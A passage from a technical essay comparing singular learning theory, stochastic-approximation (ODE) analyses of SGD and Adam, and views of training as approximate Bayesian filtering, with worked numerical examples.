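An optimization limit can also explain why n times the excess loss exceeds d/2. Stopping SGD early can leave any amount of avoidable loss, whereas the growing-coefficient and skill-by-skill accounts assume that the learner uses its data well. These explanations are compatible, since the statistics of text may determine which patterns remain to be learned and the optimizer may determine how long it takes to learn them. To the extent that optimization time determines the curve, the measured exponent is weak evidence about the learning coefficient.

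### Vaintrob's criticism of singular asymptotics

In the essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that singular learning theory can fail at realistic scales even for an exact Bayesian. Vaintrob accepts the theorems and sees value in the experiments that use LLC estimates, but objects to explaining those experiments by an expansion around a singularity.

Part of the argument is that the remainder in Watanabe's expansion is large when a network has many parameters. In the worst case, the sample size needed to guarantee the prediction grows exponentially in some power of the number of parameters. Vaintrob therefore calls the defence that the theory is mathematically correct "true but boring" for realistic models.

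A small change to the loss usually gives a degenerate minimum ordinary curvature, so the true limit is often nearly the classical one. The exception is degeneracy caused by exact symmetries of the network. In the earlier example, δw² + w⁴, the classical coefficient of 1/2 appears only once n approaches 1/δ², which is one million examples for δ = 0.001. The example also suggests a limited defence of singular models, since treating the minimum as singular gives the right answer over a long range of n if the small terms are well separated in size from the large ones.

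Vaintrob's main counterexample is a two-layer network trained with squared error on modular addition, which is finding the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by a fixed number. A mean-field analysis, which treats the network as a large population of similar neurons, predicts the Bayesian solution. In that solution, each neuron's input weights are, to leading order, independent draws from one fixed distribution. No single neuron computes the answer, but the neurons' average is nearly correct because their random errors cancel. The free energy is then roughly a fixed amount per neuron, given by an integral over the weight distribution.

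This differs testably from a singular expansion, in which the learning coefficient is always a rational number fixed by the geometry near the best parameters. The integral need not be rational and doesn't come from a small region around any one solution. Vaintrob reports that Langevin sampling experiments confirm the mean-field predictions, which hold in an idealized setting until n becomes exponentially large in the number of neurons. For this network, the 1/n regime may exist only at sample sizes too large to reach in practice.

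A second example is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. Singular learning theory makes a distinctive prediction when some singular values of the matrix are exactly zero and n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero one. Vaintrob notes that most singular values in trained networks roughly follow a power law i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5, so there is no gap between large and negligible values. With 4,096 singular values, α = 0.4 and n = 100, the boundary between large and negligible is near 0.1, and about 1,730 of the values lie within a factor of two of it. Treating each of these as either zero or large would be a poor approximation. Vaintrob also asserts that the singular prediction gives the wrong power law for the free energy, but the essay omits the derivation, so this claim has less support than the modular-addition result.

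Experiments can partly settle whether an asymptotic formula works at a given n. With a correction for the prior, the free-energy formula worked well for the posterior transition in Chen and colleagues' autoencoder. That model has few parameters and clearly separated solutions, so it avoids both of Vaintrob's difficulties. Language models have billions of parameters, and at least one of them, Pythia-1B, has no gap in its curvature spectrum.

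Vaintrob proposes describing the measured quantities in terms of statistical physics and treating the LLC estimate as a heat capacity. The estimate can then track changes in a network, or distinguish memorizing solutions from general ones, even if it doesn't equal the coefficient of log n in Watanabe's expansion. Vaintrob also allows that singularities may matter in a smaller set of variables than the weights, but those variables would have to be identified before anyone could calculate their learning coefficient.

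## Training as stochastic approximation

If optimization time shapes the loss curves of language models, a theory of the optimizer, such as stochastic approximation, may describe them better than a theory of the posterior. Stochastic approximation means finding a zero of an averaged function from noisy evaluations. In one-pass training, that function is the gradient of the population loss, and each fresh batch supplies one noisy evaluation. The theory needs no prior, posterior or fixed dataset. Its predictions depend on the learning-rate schedule, which does not appear in Watanabe's theorems.

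### The Robbins–Monro recursion

Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced the method in 1951. Applied to a population loss L, their recursion is

wᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ − ηᵢ(∇L(wᵢ) + ξᵢ),

where the noise ξᵢ has mean zero given everything that happened before step i. The standard conditions on the step sizes are

Σ ηᵢ = ∞ and Σ ηᵢ² < ∞.

The first condition lets the parameters travel any distance. Each step adds noise with variance proportional to ηᵢ², so the second condition keeps the total variance finite. Step sizes of ηᵢ = 1/i satisfy both.

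In the earlier example of estimating a Gaussian mean, steps of 1/(i + 1)² have a finite sum, and half of the initial error remains no matter how many examples arrive. With constant steps, the estimate never stops fluctuating. With steps of 1/i, the estimate after n examples is their average.

### The ODE method

Ljung (1976), in *Analysis of Recursive Stochastic Algorithms*, showed how an ordinary differential equation (ODE) can describe such a recursion. Take m consecutive steps that are small enough for the parameters to barely move. Together they give

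wᵢ₊ₘ ≈ wᵢ − ∇L(wᵢ) · Σ ηⱼ − Σ ηⱼξⱼ.

As in the earlier comparison of slope and noise, the gradient term grows in proportion to m and the noise term only as √m, so over many small steps the noise averages out. If we measure time by the sum of the step sizes, τ = Σ ηⱼ, the parameters approximately follow

dw/dτ = −∇L(w).

This equation is called gradient flow. Two runs that start at the same point but use different schedules follow the same curve at different speeds. How far a run has moved along the curve depends on the accumulated τ, not the number of examples.

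*A Dynamical System Approach to Stochastic Approximations* (Benaim, 1996) proves a general result that builds on work by Ljung and by Harold Kushner and Dean Clark. It assumes that the parameters stay bounded, that the step sizes shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, and that the noise accumulated over any fixed stretch of τ tends to zero. The points that the parameters converge to or keep returning to then form a connected set of complete solutions of the ODE. This set is also chain-recurrent, meaning that one can leave any point in it and return by following the ODE with occasional jumps, however small the jumps are required to be.

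The jumps matter when the ODE is not a gradient flow. Suppose a flow runs one way around a circle and stops at two points. An exact solution halts at the first one it reaches, but a path with tiny jumps can pass both and circle forever. This can't happen in gradient flow, because the loss always falls between critical points. Benaim shows that the parameters converge to a critical point if the critical points are isolated.

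Ljung proves that any point the parameters can converge to must be stable if the noise there acts in every direction. When the stationary points are isolated, the parameters therefore either converge to a local minimum or go to infinity. The noise averages out along the path, but it keeps the parameters from converging to a saddle point.

Benaim relaxes the second Robbins–Monro condition. If the noisy gradients have q ≥ 2 finite moments, he requires only that Σ ηᵢ^(1+q/2) be finite. With six finite moments, for example, the steps can shrink as slowly as i^(−0.3).

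The singular models that Watanabe's theory addresses don't meet all of these conditions. Their best parameters form connected surfaces, so their critical points are not isolated. If the loss takes only finitely many values at the critical points, the parameters still approach the set of critical points but may not settle at any single point. The noise can also vanish along flat directions, which violates Ljung's condition for excluding unstable points.

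These results all concern the limit of infinite τ. For an unfinished run, a finite-time theorem of Ljung is more relevant. It bounds the probability that the parameters stray more than a given distance from the ODE solution, and the bound shrinks with the step sizes. The theorem requires the solution to be exponentially stable, so that nearby solutions converge. This condition fails near a saddle, where nearby solutions separate and a little noise can change when and where the parameters leave.

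### Constant step sizes

With a constant step size, the parameters eventually fluctuate around a minimum, following the stationary distribution described earlier if one exists. *Revisiting Step-Size Assumptions in Stochastic Approximation* (2024) summarizes the standard result that the mean squared distance from the solution is on the order of the step size.

The expected parameters can also differ slightly from the ODE solution. According to *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (2024), this difference is at most of order η at all times, given a stability assumption. Without that assumption, the error bound could grow exponentially with the number of steps. The result allows noise that is correlated between steps, so successive training examples need not be independent.

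### What Adam and a schedule change

Pretraining never reaches the limit that these theorems describe. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) lists the published learning rates of well-known language models. GPT-3's fell from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁶ and DeepSeek-V3's from 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 7.3 × 10⁻⁶, so neither reached zero. The accumulated τ is also finite, for example 10 for a run of 100,000 steps at an average rate of 10⁻⁴. The ODE can still describe a finite stretch of training, but the theorems about where the parameters end up do not apply.

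A changing data mixture is also a problem. The method allows dependent examples, but it assumes that the average gradient at a given parameter value settles to a fixed value. When developers change the mixture between stages, they change this average and therefore the ODE.

Adam doesn't follow gradient flow even when its steps are small. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and its step is proportional to the first average divided by the square root of the second. Dereich and Jentzen (2024), in *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer*, hold the weights fixed, average this step over fresh batches, and call the result the Adam vector field. They prove that Adam follows the ODE given by this field. Adam therefore converges to zeros of the field, which are typically not critical points of the loss.

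The discrepancy arises because both running averages come from the same random gradients, and the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. In the extreme case where Adam has no memory, which the theorem doesn't cover, each step would depend only on the sign of the latest gradient. With one example per batch, an estimate of the mean would settle at the median, which is 0.69 for exponentially distributed data with mean 1.

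Dereich and colleagues proved a sharp version of this result for finding the mean of data that take two values. With suitably shrinking steps, Adam converges to the mean if and only if the data are symmetrically distributed, meaning the two values are equally likely or only one occurs. SGD finds the mean in every case. Adam's failure requires noisy gradients, since *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (2026) proves that Adam converges to a critical point when it receives exact gradients.

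In practice the error is probably small. For strongly convex losses and large enough batches, Dereich and colleagues bound the distance from the minimum by a constant times (1 − β₂)/M plus a constant times √η, where M is the batch size, η is the learning rate, and β₂ sets how slowly Adam's running average of squared gradients decays. If we ignore the constants and set β₂ = 0.95, the first term is larger than the second only at learning rates below about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ for M = 32, and below about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for Instella's batches of 4,096 sequences. These figures are only a rough guide, because a language model's loss is not convex. AdamW's weight decay also changes the field, as does Muon, a newer optimizer that some developers now use for most weights.

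### Deterministic loss curves in high dimension

The classical theory fixes the number of parameters and lets the step size shrink. Since work by David Saad and Sara Solla in the mid-1990s, physicists and mathematicians have also studied a limit in which the dimension grows. They track a few summary statistics instead of individual weights. A typical one is the overlap between the network's weights and the weights that generated the labels.

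*Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* (Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues, 2023) proves that, as the input dimension d grows, the loss curve of one-pass SGD becomes the same in every run and follows a system of deterministic ODEs. The proof assumes that the inputs are Gaussian and that the labels and predictions depend on them only through a fixed number of directions. The step size is γ/d, and time t is the number of examples divided by d. The result holds even when γ is large.

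Linear regression is the simplest case. Let the input coordinates be independent with variance 1, let the label noise have variance σ², and let D be the squared distance between the current and true weights. Averaging the change in D over one step gives

dD/dt = −2γD + γ²(D + σ²).

The first term comes from gradient flow and the second from the noise, which moves the weights a little in each of d directions. These movements are random, but their total squared length is nearly the same every time, so in this limit the noise adds a predictable amount to D. With γ = 0.5 and σ = 1, D settles at 1/3, whereas gradient flow would take it to zero. At γ = 2 or above, the weights do not settle.

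*Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (Gheissari and Jagannath, 2025) relaxes the Gaussian assumption by replacing isotropic Gaussian mixtures with mixtures whose coordinates are independent and have the same means and variances. The ODEs stay the same if the initial and true weights are spread over many coordinates, but they can change if the initial weights line up with a coordinate. The fluctuations around fixed points depend on the distribution even when the ODEs do not. *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (2025) finds that at a critical step size, the ODE keeps the overlap at zero forever, and learning appears only in the fluctuations.

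*High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends the approach to networks that represent each coefficient of a linear model by products of weights. The individual weights still move randomly in the limit, but the randomness in the summary statistics becomes negligible.

Reusing data eventually invalidates the one-pass equations. In *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, Sclocchi and Wyart (2023) trained a perceptron, a linear classifier, on P stored examples. Two summary statistics followed the one-pass equations until the fraction of examples not yet fitted fell to about d/P. The training and test errors then began to differ. In one experiment, d/P was about 1.6% (d = 128, P = 8,192).

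*Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks* (Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, 2018) derives a deterministic limit for wide networks with an error proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of hidden units. This resembles Watanabe's λ/n only in notation, because n there is the sample size.

These theorems show that one-pass learning curves can be predictable even when no distribution over parameters has equilibrated, but none of them covers a transformer trained on text.

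### Plateaus and sudden drops

Loss curves often stay flat for a long time and then fall suddenly. A posterior can produce this pattern when it moves between solutions as the sample size n grows. The pattern also arises from gradient flow near a saddle, which does not involve n.

Suppose y = uv + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 and the true product of the two parameters is 1. The excess loss is ½(1 − uv)², which has a saddle at the origin. If the parameters start equal, they remain equal under gradient flow, and their common value a obeys

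da/dτ = a(1 − a²).

When a starts at 0.001, the excess loss is 0.50 at first and still 0.48 at τ = 5. It then falls to 0.13 at τ = 6.9 and 0.0001 at τ = 9. The plateau lasts about log(1/a₀), where a₀ is the starting value of a, so starting ten times closer to the saddle delays the drop by 2.3 units of τ.

At a constant learning rate of 0.001, the drop comes after about 6,900 examples. The posterior moves away from the origin much sooner. Each example lowers the log-likelihood of parameters near the origin by ½ nat on average relative to the best parameters, so after 20 examples their likelihood is typically about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times smaller. The plateau before the drop is therefore due to the slowness of the optimizer rather than a shortage of data.

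Varying the learning rate can separate the two explanations experimentally. Halving a small learning rate doubles the number of examples that SGD needs before the drop. The learning rate has no effect on the posterior, so a transition driven by sample size would still occur after the same number of examples.

At the exact origin, both the gradient and its noise are zero, so SGD never leaves. Ljung's condition, which requires noise in every direction, fails there. In less degenerate models, the noise itself starts moving SGD away.

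High-dimensional problems have longer plateaus. *Online Learning and Information Exponents* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) builds on a result of Gérard Ben Arous and colleagues about labels that depend on a single direction of a d-dimensional Gaussian input. A randomly initialized weight vector has an overlap m of about 1/√d with that direction. While m is small, it grows at a rate proportional to m^(ℓ−1), where ℓ, the information exponent, is the lowest degree of a non-constant term in the label function's Hermite expansion.

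If ℓ = 3, early growth follows dm/dt = m² in suitable units of time. With d = 10,000, the overlap starts near 0.01 and takes 90 units to reach 0.1. The overlap would reach 0.5 only 8 units later if the same equation still held. SGD with one example per step needs on the order of d examples to escape when ℓ = 1, d log d when ℓ = 2, and d^(ℓ−1) when ℓ is larger. For ℓ = 3 and d = 10,000, that is about 100 million examples.

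Arnaboldi and colleagues also show that increasing the batch size up to about d^(ℓ/2) reduces the number of steps without increasing the number of examples. For ℓ = 3 and d = 10,000, this limit is one million. Above it, SGD needs more examples in total. The length of such a plateau therefore depends on the target, the starting point and how the optimizer uses its examples. The local learning coefficient is not defined at a saddle, so it cannot predict this length.

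### Excess loss at a regular minimum

At a regular minimum, with positive curvature in every direction, stochastic approximation and Bayesian theory can give the same excess loss. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) restates a theorem of Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky. With suitable step sizes, the average of all the parameters along the path has the smallest covariance that such a procedure can reach asymptotically. If H is the curvature matrix and C is the covariance of the single-example gradients, this covariance is H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n, and the expected excess loss is

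tr(CH⁻¹)/(2n).

If the model class contains the true distribution, C equals H and the excess loss is d/(2n). This equals λ/n, because λ = d/2 at a regular minimum.

The agreement depends on the step-size schedule. Suppose step i has size a/i and the iterates are not averaged. In a direction with curvature h, the initial displacement shrinks as n^(−ah) over n examples, so its contribution to the excess loss shrinks as n^(−2ah). With a = 1 and h = 0.1, a million examples reduce that contribution only about 16-fold. Averaging works with larger steps, which remove the initial error faster. At a constant step size, however, *On Linear Stochastic Approximation* (2020) finds that the covariance of the average keeps an additional term that depends on the step size.

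A similar dependence appears in neural networks. Xu and Zhu (2021), in *One-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparametrized Two-layer Neural Networks*, use steps of at most θ/(t + 1), with θ below 1/4. At the largest allowed step sizes, their bound contains a factor that shrinks roughly as t^(−θμ), where μ measures how strongly the network responds to a component of the target. With θ = 0.2 and μ = 0.1, training on a million examples reduces that factor by only about 24%.

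### Excess loss at a singular minimum

Now suppose y = w² + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and the true w is zero. The excess loss is ½w⁴, so λ = 1/4 and the Bayesian excess loss is 1/(4n). Gradient flow follows

dw/dτ = −2w³,

which gives 1/w² = 1/w₀² + 4τ for a starting value w₀. If T is the sum of all the step sizes and is large, w² is about 1/(4T). The excess loss is therefore about

1/(32T²).

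The table compares three schedules after one million examples.

| Learner | T | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, steps of 1/i | 14.4 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SGD, constant steps of 0.0001 | 100 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| SGD, steps of 0.1/√i | 200 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Bayesian forecaster | – | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The learning coefficient is 1/4 in every row, but the excess loss of SGD varies about 200-fold. Step sizes of 1/i reproduce the Bayesian rate when we estimate a Gaussian mean, but here they give an excess loss more than 600 times the Bayesian value. With that schedule, T grows as log n, so ten times as much data reduces the excess loss by about 26%. The first few steps are too large for the ODE to be reliable, but starting the schedule at 1/100 gives an excess loss of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, which does not change the conclusion.

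Averaging w over the run increases the excess loss in this model. Under gradient flow with constant steps, the average is about twice the final value of w, so its excess loss is 16 times as large.

Flatter minima help a Bayesian forecaster but slow gradient descent. If the excess loss is proportional to w^(2k), with k at least 2, then the learning coefficient λ is 1/(2k), and gradient flow reduces the excess loss as T^(−k/(k−1)). Raising k from 2 to 3 lowers λ from 1/4 to 1/6, which helps the forecaster, but it also slows the decay of the excess loss under gradient flow from T^(−2) to T^(−3/2).

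The ODE is not always right about this model either, because it leaves out the noise. The gradient on one example is 2w³ − 2wξ, where ξ is the noise in y, so each SGD step multiplies w by

1 − 2ηw² + 2ηξ.

When w is near zero, the logarithm of this factor's absolute value averages about −2η², so the noise tends to shrink w. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, it lowers log|w| by about 200 over a million examples, and a typical run ends with a far smaller excess loss than the Bayesian forecaster's. SGD does well here because the true w is exactly where the gradient noise vanishes. A Bayesian has to allow for other values of w, and SGD would lose its advantage if the true w were, for example, 0.1.

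### The missing measure of complexity

Gradient flow depends on the loss only through its slope along the path. It doesn't measure how complex a solution is, how many bits are needed to specify it, or how much of the surrounding parameter space performs equally well. It distinguishes two solutions with the same loss only by which one the path reaches. Solving the ODE for a language model is also no easier than training the model. The high-dimensional theories avoid this difficulty only for models with a few known summary statistics.

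Defenders of the optimizer's view can reply with Aitchison's argument that when every example is fresh, SGD already optimizes the population loss, so training needs no separate complexity penalty. They can also point to the information exponent, which measures how hard a target is for SGD to find. But this measure applies to simple targets with Gaussian inputs, and it doesn't measure the complexity of the solution.

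Researchers in singular learning theory have two replies. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make the stronger claim that the solutions SGD favours at step t resemble those a posterior favours at some n that grows with t. The examples above make this hard to accept in general, since a change of schedule can shift SGD's transitions and change its excess loss without changing the posterior. They do not contradict Murfet's weaker claim that the posterior is a probe of the landscape around trained weights. The probe provides a local measurement that the ODE lacks, but its usefulness depends on how reliable the estimates are, and they are least reliable at the unfinished checkpoints where the ODE view applies most naturally.

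## Training as approximate Bayesian filtering

A Bayesian filter keeps a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, called its belief, and updates it by applying Bayes' rule once for each new observation, much as one-pass training uses each example once. After 50 observations, an exact filter's belief is the posterior given those 50, even if more data would change it. Bayesian inference therefore doesn't require a process to mix or converge to equilibrium.

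### The mean of a stream of numbers

In the earlier example of estimating the mean of Gaussian data with variance 1, SGD updates its estimate w after example xₜ by

w ← w + ηₜ(xₜ − w).

With ηₜ = 1/t, w is the average of the examples so far. Under a flat prior, the posterior after t examples is a Gaussian with this average as its mean and 1/t as its variance. SGD therefore reproduces the posterior mean exactly at every t, and its step size equals the posterior variance.

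With a constant step η, each example has 1 − η times the weight of the next one. The variance of w around the true mean settles at η/(2 − η), the same as for a posterior based on (2 − η)/η examples. For η = 0.01, that is 199 examples, however long the run lasts, and an example loses half its influence after 69 more.

A Kalman filter makes the same updates if its model allows the mean to drift. The Kalman filter is the exact Bayesian filter for linear models with Gaussian noise, as *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026) restates. Before each example, it adds the drift variance q to its current variance P. It then moves its estimate by a fraction (P + q)/(P + q + 1) of the prediction error. In the steady state this fraction equals η if

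q = η²/(1 − η),

which is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ per step for η = 0.01. The filter's own variance is then 0.01, the width of a posterior on 100 examples rather than 199, because it also has to allow for recent drift. If the mean is in fact fixed, the filter overstates its uncertainty, and the constant step wastes data.

A constant step also implies a prior. Using η = 0.01 from the first example treats the starting value as if it summarized 99 earlier examples. That would be an odd assumption about randomly initialized weights, and the small steps of a learning-rate warmup imply an even stronger prior.

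### Natural gradient as a Kalman filter

A neural network's output is not linear in its weights. The extended Kalman filter deals with this by replacing the network with a linear approximation around the current weights. Ollivier (2017), in *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter*, proves that for weights that do not drift, this filter is identical to online natural gradient descent, which multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. If Jₜ is the running average of that matrix and Pₜ is the filter's covariance, then

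Pₜ = Jₜ⁻¹/(t + 1).

The learning rate and the averaging rate for J must both be 1/(t + 1), and the network must predict the mean of an exponential-family distribution, which includes Gaussian outputs and softmax probabilities over tokens. Under these conditions the two algorithms agree at every step, not just asymptotically. But neither is exact Bayesian inference for a nonlinear network, so the theorem does not show that natural gradient descent computes the posterior.

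Learning rates larger than 1/t correspond to forgetting earlier examples. A constant rate η multiplies the log-likelihood of all earlier examples by 1 − η at each step. With a rate of about 1/√t, the belief is based on roughly the last √t examples. The prior fades too, and Ollivier shows that preserving it requires weight decay and an extra term in the Fisher matrix. He also notes that the 1/t rate is far from optimal when training starts a long way from the solution.

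The full matrix is too large to use for language models. OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion parameters, so its matrix would have about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ entries.

### Adam as a filter for drifting weights

Aitchison (2018), in *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods*, avoids the large matrix by giving each weight its own Gaussian belief. Each weight's best value changes as the other weights train. Aitchison models this change as random drift with variance η² per step, plus a weak pull towards zero. The filter's observation is the minibatch gradient g. For a quadratic loss, the gradient's mean is proportional to the distance from the best value, and Aitchison takes its noise variance to equal the curvature.

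With g² standing in for the unknown curvature, each observation adds g² to the precision 1/σ². Drift removes about η²/σ⁴ per step. These balance when

σ² = η/√⟨g²⟩,

where ⟨g²⟩ is the average squared gradient. The filter multiplies the gradient by σ², so this is Adam's update. If the drift were proportional to the current uncertainty, as in Ollivier's version of forgetting, the square root would disappear. Where gradients are very small, σ² stays at the prior variance and the method reduces to SGD. The pull towards zero becomes the weight decay of AdamW. Aitchison adds momentum by hand.

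The drift in this derivation comes from ignoring the correlations between weights, not from changes in the data. The variance σ² therefore describes uncertainty about the best value of one weight given the current values of all the others, and it does not shrink as examples accumulate. The filter's memory is about 1/(η√⟨g²⟩) steps, where g is the gradient summed over a batch. Using OPEN-1B's median gradient norm and its batches of about five million tokens, and assuming Adam with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, a typical weight would have a memory of about 300 of the run's 81,000 updates. Memory varies greatly between weights, but on this reading the belief depends on a small fraction of the data.

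Aitchison tested the resulting optimizer on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet trained with it had an error of 4.84%, compared with 5.08% for AdamW and 5.17% for SGD. On CIFAR-100, SGD was slightly better. These runs lasted more than 200 epochs, so they don't test one-pass filtering.

### The Bayesian learning rule

Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, derive many algorithms from a single objective. They choose a family of distributions q over the weights and minimize

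(average total loss under q) − (entropy of q),

where the total loss includes a term for the prior. If q can be any distribution, the minimum is the posterior. Within a restricted family, it is the member closest to the posterior in KL divergence. The Bayesian learning rule follows the natural gradient of this objective with respect to the parameters of q.

| Algorithm | Belief | Further approximations |
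|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | Gaussian, full covariance | None for linear Gaussian models |
| SGD | Gaussian, fixed covariance | Loss at the mean instead of the average loss; minibatches |
| Adam | Gaussian, one variance per weight | As for SGD, plus squared gradients for curvature, a square root, and separate averaging rates |

Khan and Rue do not claim that these algorithms work well because they can be derived from the rule. The derivation of SGD gives little reason to call SGD Bayesian, since the analyst fixes the covariance in advance and training never changes it. SGD's single point also cannot be treated as an infinitely narrow belief, because the entropy would be minus infinity and the objective would be meaningless.

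The rule normally makes repeated updates on a fixed dataset. Jones, Chang and Murphy (2024), in *Bayesian Online Natural Gradient (BONG)*, turn it into a filter that takes one natural-gradient step of size one per observation, starting from the previous belief. They drop the usual penalty for moving away from that belief, because its gradient is zero at the starting point. The method is exact for conjugate models, in which the posterior has the same form as the prior. For these models, each update adds the observation's statistics to a running sum and increases a counter by one.

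### Tests on language models

Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, trained more than 1,300 language models and found that Adam performs close to its best when its two running averages have the same memory. They show that these averages are then an online Gaussian estimate of the mean m and variance s² of each weight's gradient. Adam's step is proportional to

m/√(m² + s²),

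so it takes smaller steps where the gradient is noisier. With the common setting of 0.95, the memory is about 20 updates. This is approximate Bayesian filtering, but of the gradient, and it supplies no belief about the weights. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) and *ZEMA* (2026) build new optimizers on this interpretation.

The optimizer IVON maintains a probability distribution over the weights, storing a mean and a variance for each one, and computes gradients at weights sampled from this distribution. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) used it in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* to train GPT-2 models with up to 773 million parameters on about 50 billion tokens. The largest model reached a perplexity of 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW, using nearly the same amount of computation.

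These results show that a simple belief over weights is computationally feasible at this scale, but IVON is not a filter because it targets the final posterior throughout training. It sets each variance to 1/(N(h + δ)), where h is the estimated curvature, δ is the weight decay and N is normally the number of training examples. It uses the full N from the first step, whereas a filter's belief would start as wide as the prior and narrow as examples arrived.

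The gain from IVON is consistent with Aitchison's later argument that one-pass training has no overfitting for Bayesian averaging to correct. IVON's training loss was also as low as AdamW's or lower, which suggests better optimization rather than less overfitting. Aitchison notes that fast optimizers inspired by Bayesian ideas may be especially useful when training takes only one step on each example.

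Later extensions have not yet tested one-pass filtering over a language model's weights. Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2025), in *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction*, add corrections from an earlier belief to IVON's updates. This improved GPT-2 training but did not effectively reduce running time. *From Gradients to Riccati Geometry* (2026) proposes replacing gradient training with Kalman filtering in a single pass. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) builds Kalman filters into the layers of language models, where they track information in the context, but ordinary training still sets the weights.

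### What a single point leaves out

Estimating a Gaussian mean is a favourable case for SGD because the posterior variance depends only on the number of examples, whereas in most models it also depends on their content.

Suppose a linear regression has unit noise and a standard Gaussian prior on each weight. One feature equals 1 in every example, and another equals 1 in one example in 1,000 and is otherwise zero. After 1,000 examples, the variance is about 0.001 for the common feature's weight and still 1/2 for the rare one's. When the rare feature appears again, the exact filter moves its weight by about a third of the prediction error, while SGD with a step of 1/(t + 1) moves it by 0.1% of the error. Adam partly closes this gap because its step for the rare weight is about 32 times its step for the common one, but the filter's ratio is over 300.

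Two runs that reach the same weights after training on different data can need different updates from then on. Plain SGD can't distinguish between them because it stores only the weights.

### Gaussian beliefs at degenerate minima

Even a full covariance matrix cannot represent the posterior accurately when the best parameters form a curve. In the earlier saddle example, y = w₁w₂ + noise with a true product of 1, the best parameters lie on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. Only movement across this curve raises the loss, so the learning coefficient λ is 1/2, compared with d/2 = 1 for a regular model with two parameters.

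An extended Kalman filter centred at (1, 1) narrows its approximate posterior across the valley. If the centre stays fixed, this approximation remains as wide as the prior along the tangent line, but the valley bends away from that line. One unit along the tangent, the product is 0.5 and the excess loss is 0.125. After 10,000 examples, the likelihood there is typically e¹²⁵⁰ times lower than at the centre. Yet with a standard Gaussian prior, that point is only one standard deviation from the centre under the filter's approximation.

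Averaging the loss over the belief, as Khan and Rue's rule does before further approximation, avoids this error but introduces another. The best Gaussian must fit inside the curved valley, so its length shrinks as n^(−1/4) and its width as n^(−1/2). Minus the logarithm of its area therefore grows as (3/4) log n, whereas the exact free energy grows as (1/2) log n.

A Gaussian can give the correct λ at some degenerate minima. For an excess loss of w⁴, the best Gaussian has a width of order n^(−1/4) and gives the correct λ of 1/4. Whether a Gaussian works depends on the shape of the low-loss region as well as its flatness.

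The mixture example in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* shows another failure. SGD's average was displaced from the best fit, but the posterior mean, at 0.34 and 0.24, was displaced in the same direction, and SGD's average was much closer to the posterior mean. A Gaussian centred on the best fit would therefore be in the wrong place. The error comes more from the Gaussian description than from where SGD's iterates fell.

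### Linearization errors and data order

An extended Kalman filter never revisits its earlier approximations. Suppose y = w² + noise with variance 1, the true w is 1, and the prior has mean 3 and variance 1. At w = 3 the output has slope 6, so the first example adds 36 to the filter's precision. Near the true value the slope is about 2, so each example should add only about 4. If the noise is zero in the first ten examples, the filter ends with an estimate of 1.28 and a standard deviation of 0.09, so its estimate is three standard deviations from the truth. The exact posterior is centred near 1.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.15.

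If the prior mean is zero, the slope is zero and this filter never updates its prior, although the exact posterior concentrates around 1 and −1.

A language model starts from random weights and changes greatly during training, so its early linear approximations are unlikely to remain valid. Forgetting removes their influence, but it also discards information from the early data. A filter with constant η = 0.01 gives its examples a total weight of 100. In Chen and colleagues' autoencoder, the posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon only after about 600 examples, so this filter's posterior would keep favouring the pentagon.

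Forgetting also makes the order of the data matter. A conjugate filter for fixed parameters gives the same posterior in any order, because it only adds statistics and counts. A filter that forgets gives more weight to recent examples, and an extended Kalman filter depends on order because it linearises the model around its current estimate as each example arrives. Giving recent examples more weight could suit pretraining runs that save high-quality text for the end, but a Bayesian model would need an assumption that explains why later text is more relevant.

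The learning-rate schedule needs a similar justification. In the Gaussian example, lowering η by a factor of 10 implies that the drift variance is roughly 100 times smaller. In a filter, that change would follow from the model of the drift, but developers usually choose the schedule for its effect on the loss.

### What a filter for singular posteriors would need

To reproduce Watanabe's λ log n term, a filter must keep accumulating evidence as n grows. Its approximate posterior must also be able to fit curved valleys in the loss and keep some probability in separate regions, so that a solution with little weight now can dominate after more data.

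A mixture of Gaussians could do this in small models. Khan and Rue extend their rule to mixtures, but they note that the number of components is hard to choose and that components can collapse onto each other. For the hyperbola, each Gaussian covers a length of about n^(−1/4), so covering a fixed stretch of the valley takes about n^(1/4) components, or roughly ten for 10,000 examples. With ten independently curved directions, covering the valley would take about ten billion components. Ollivier suggests borrowing other methods from filtering, such as particle filters, which represent a belief by many sampled parameter settings. These would also need enough samples to cover the valleys.

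Better coordinates can remove the cost altogether. For y = w² + noise, the exact posterior is proportional to

φ(w) · exp(w² Σyᵢ − n w⁴/2),

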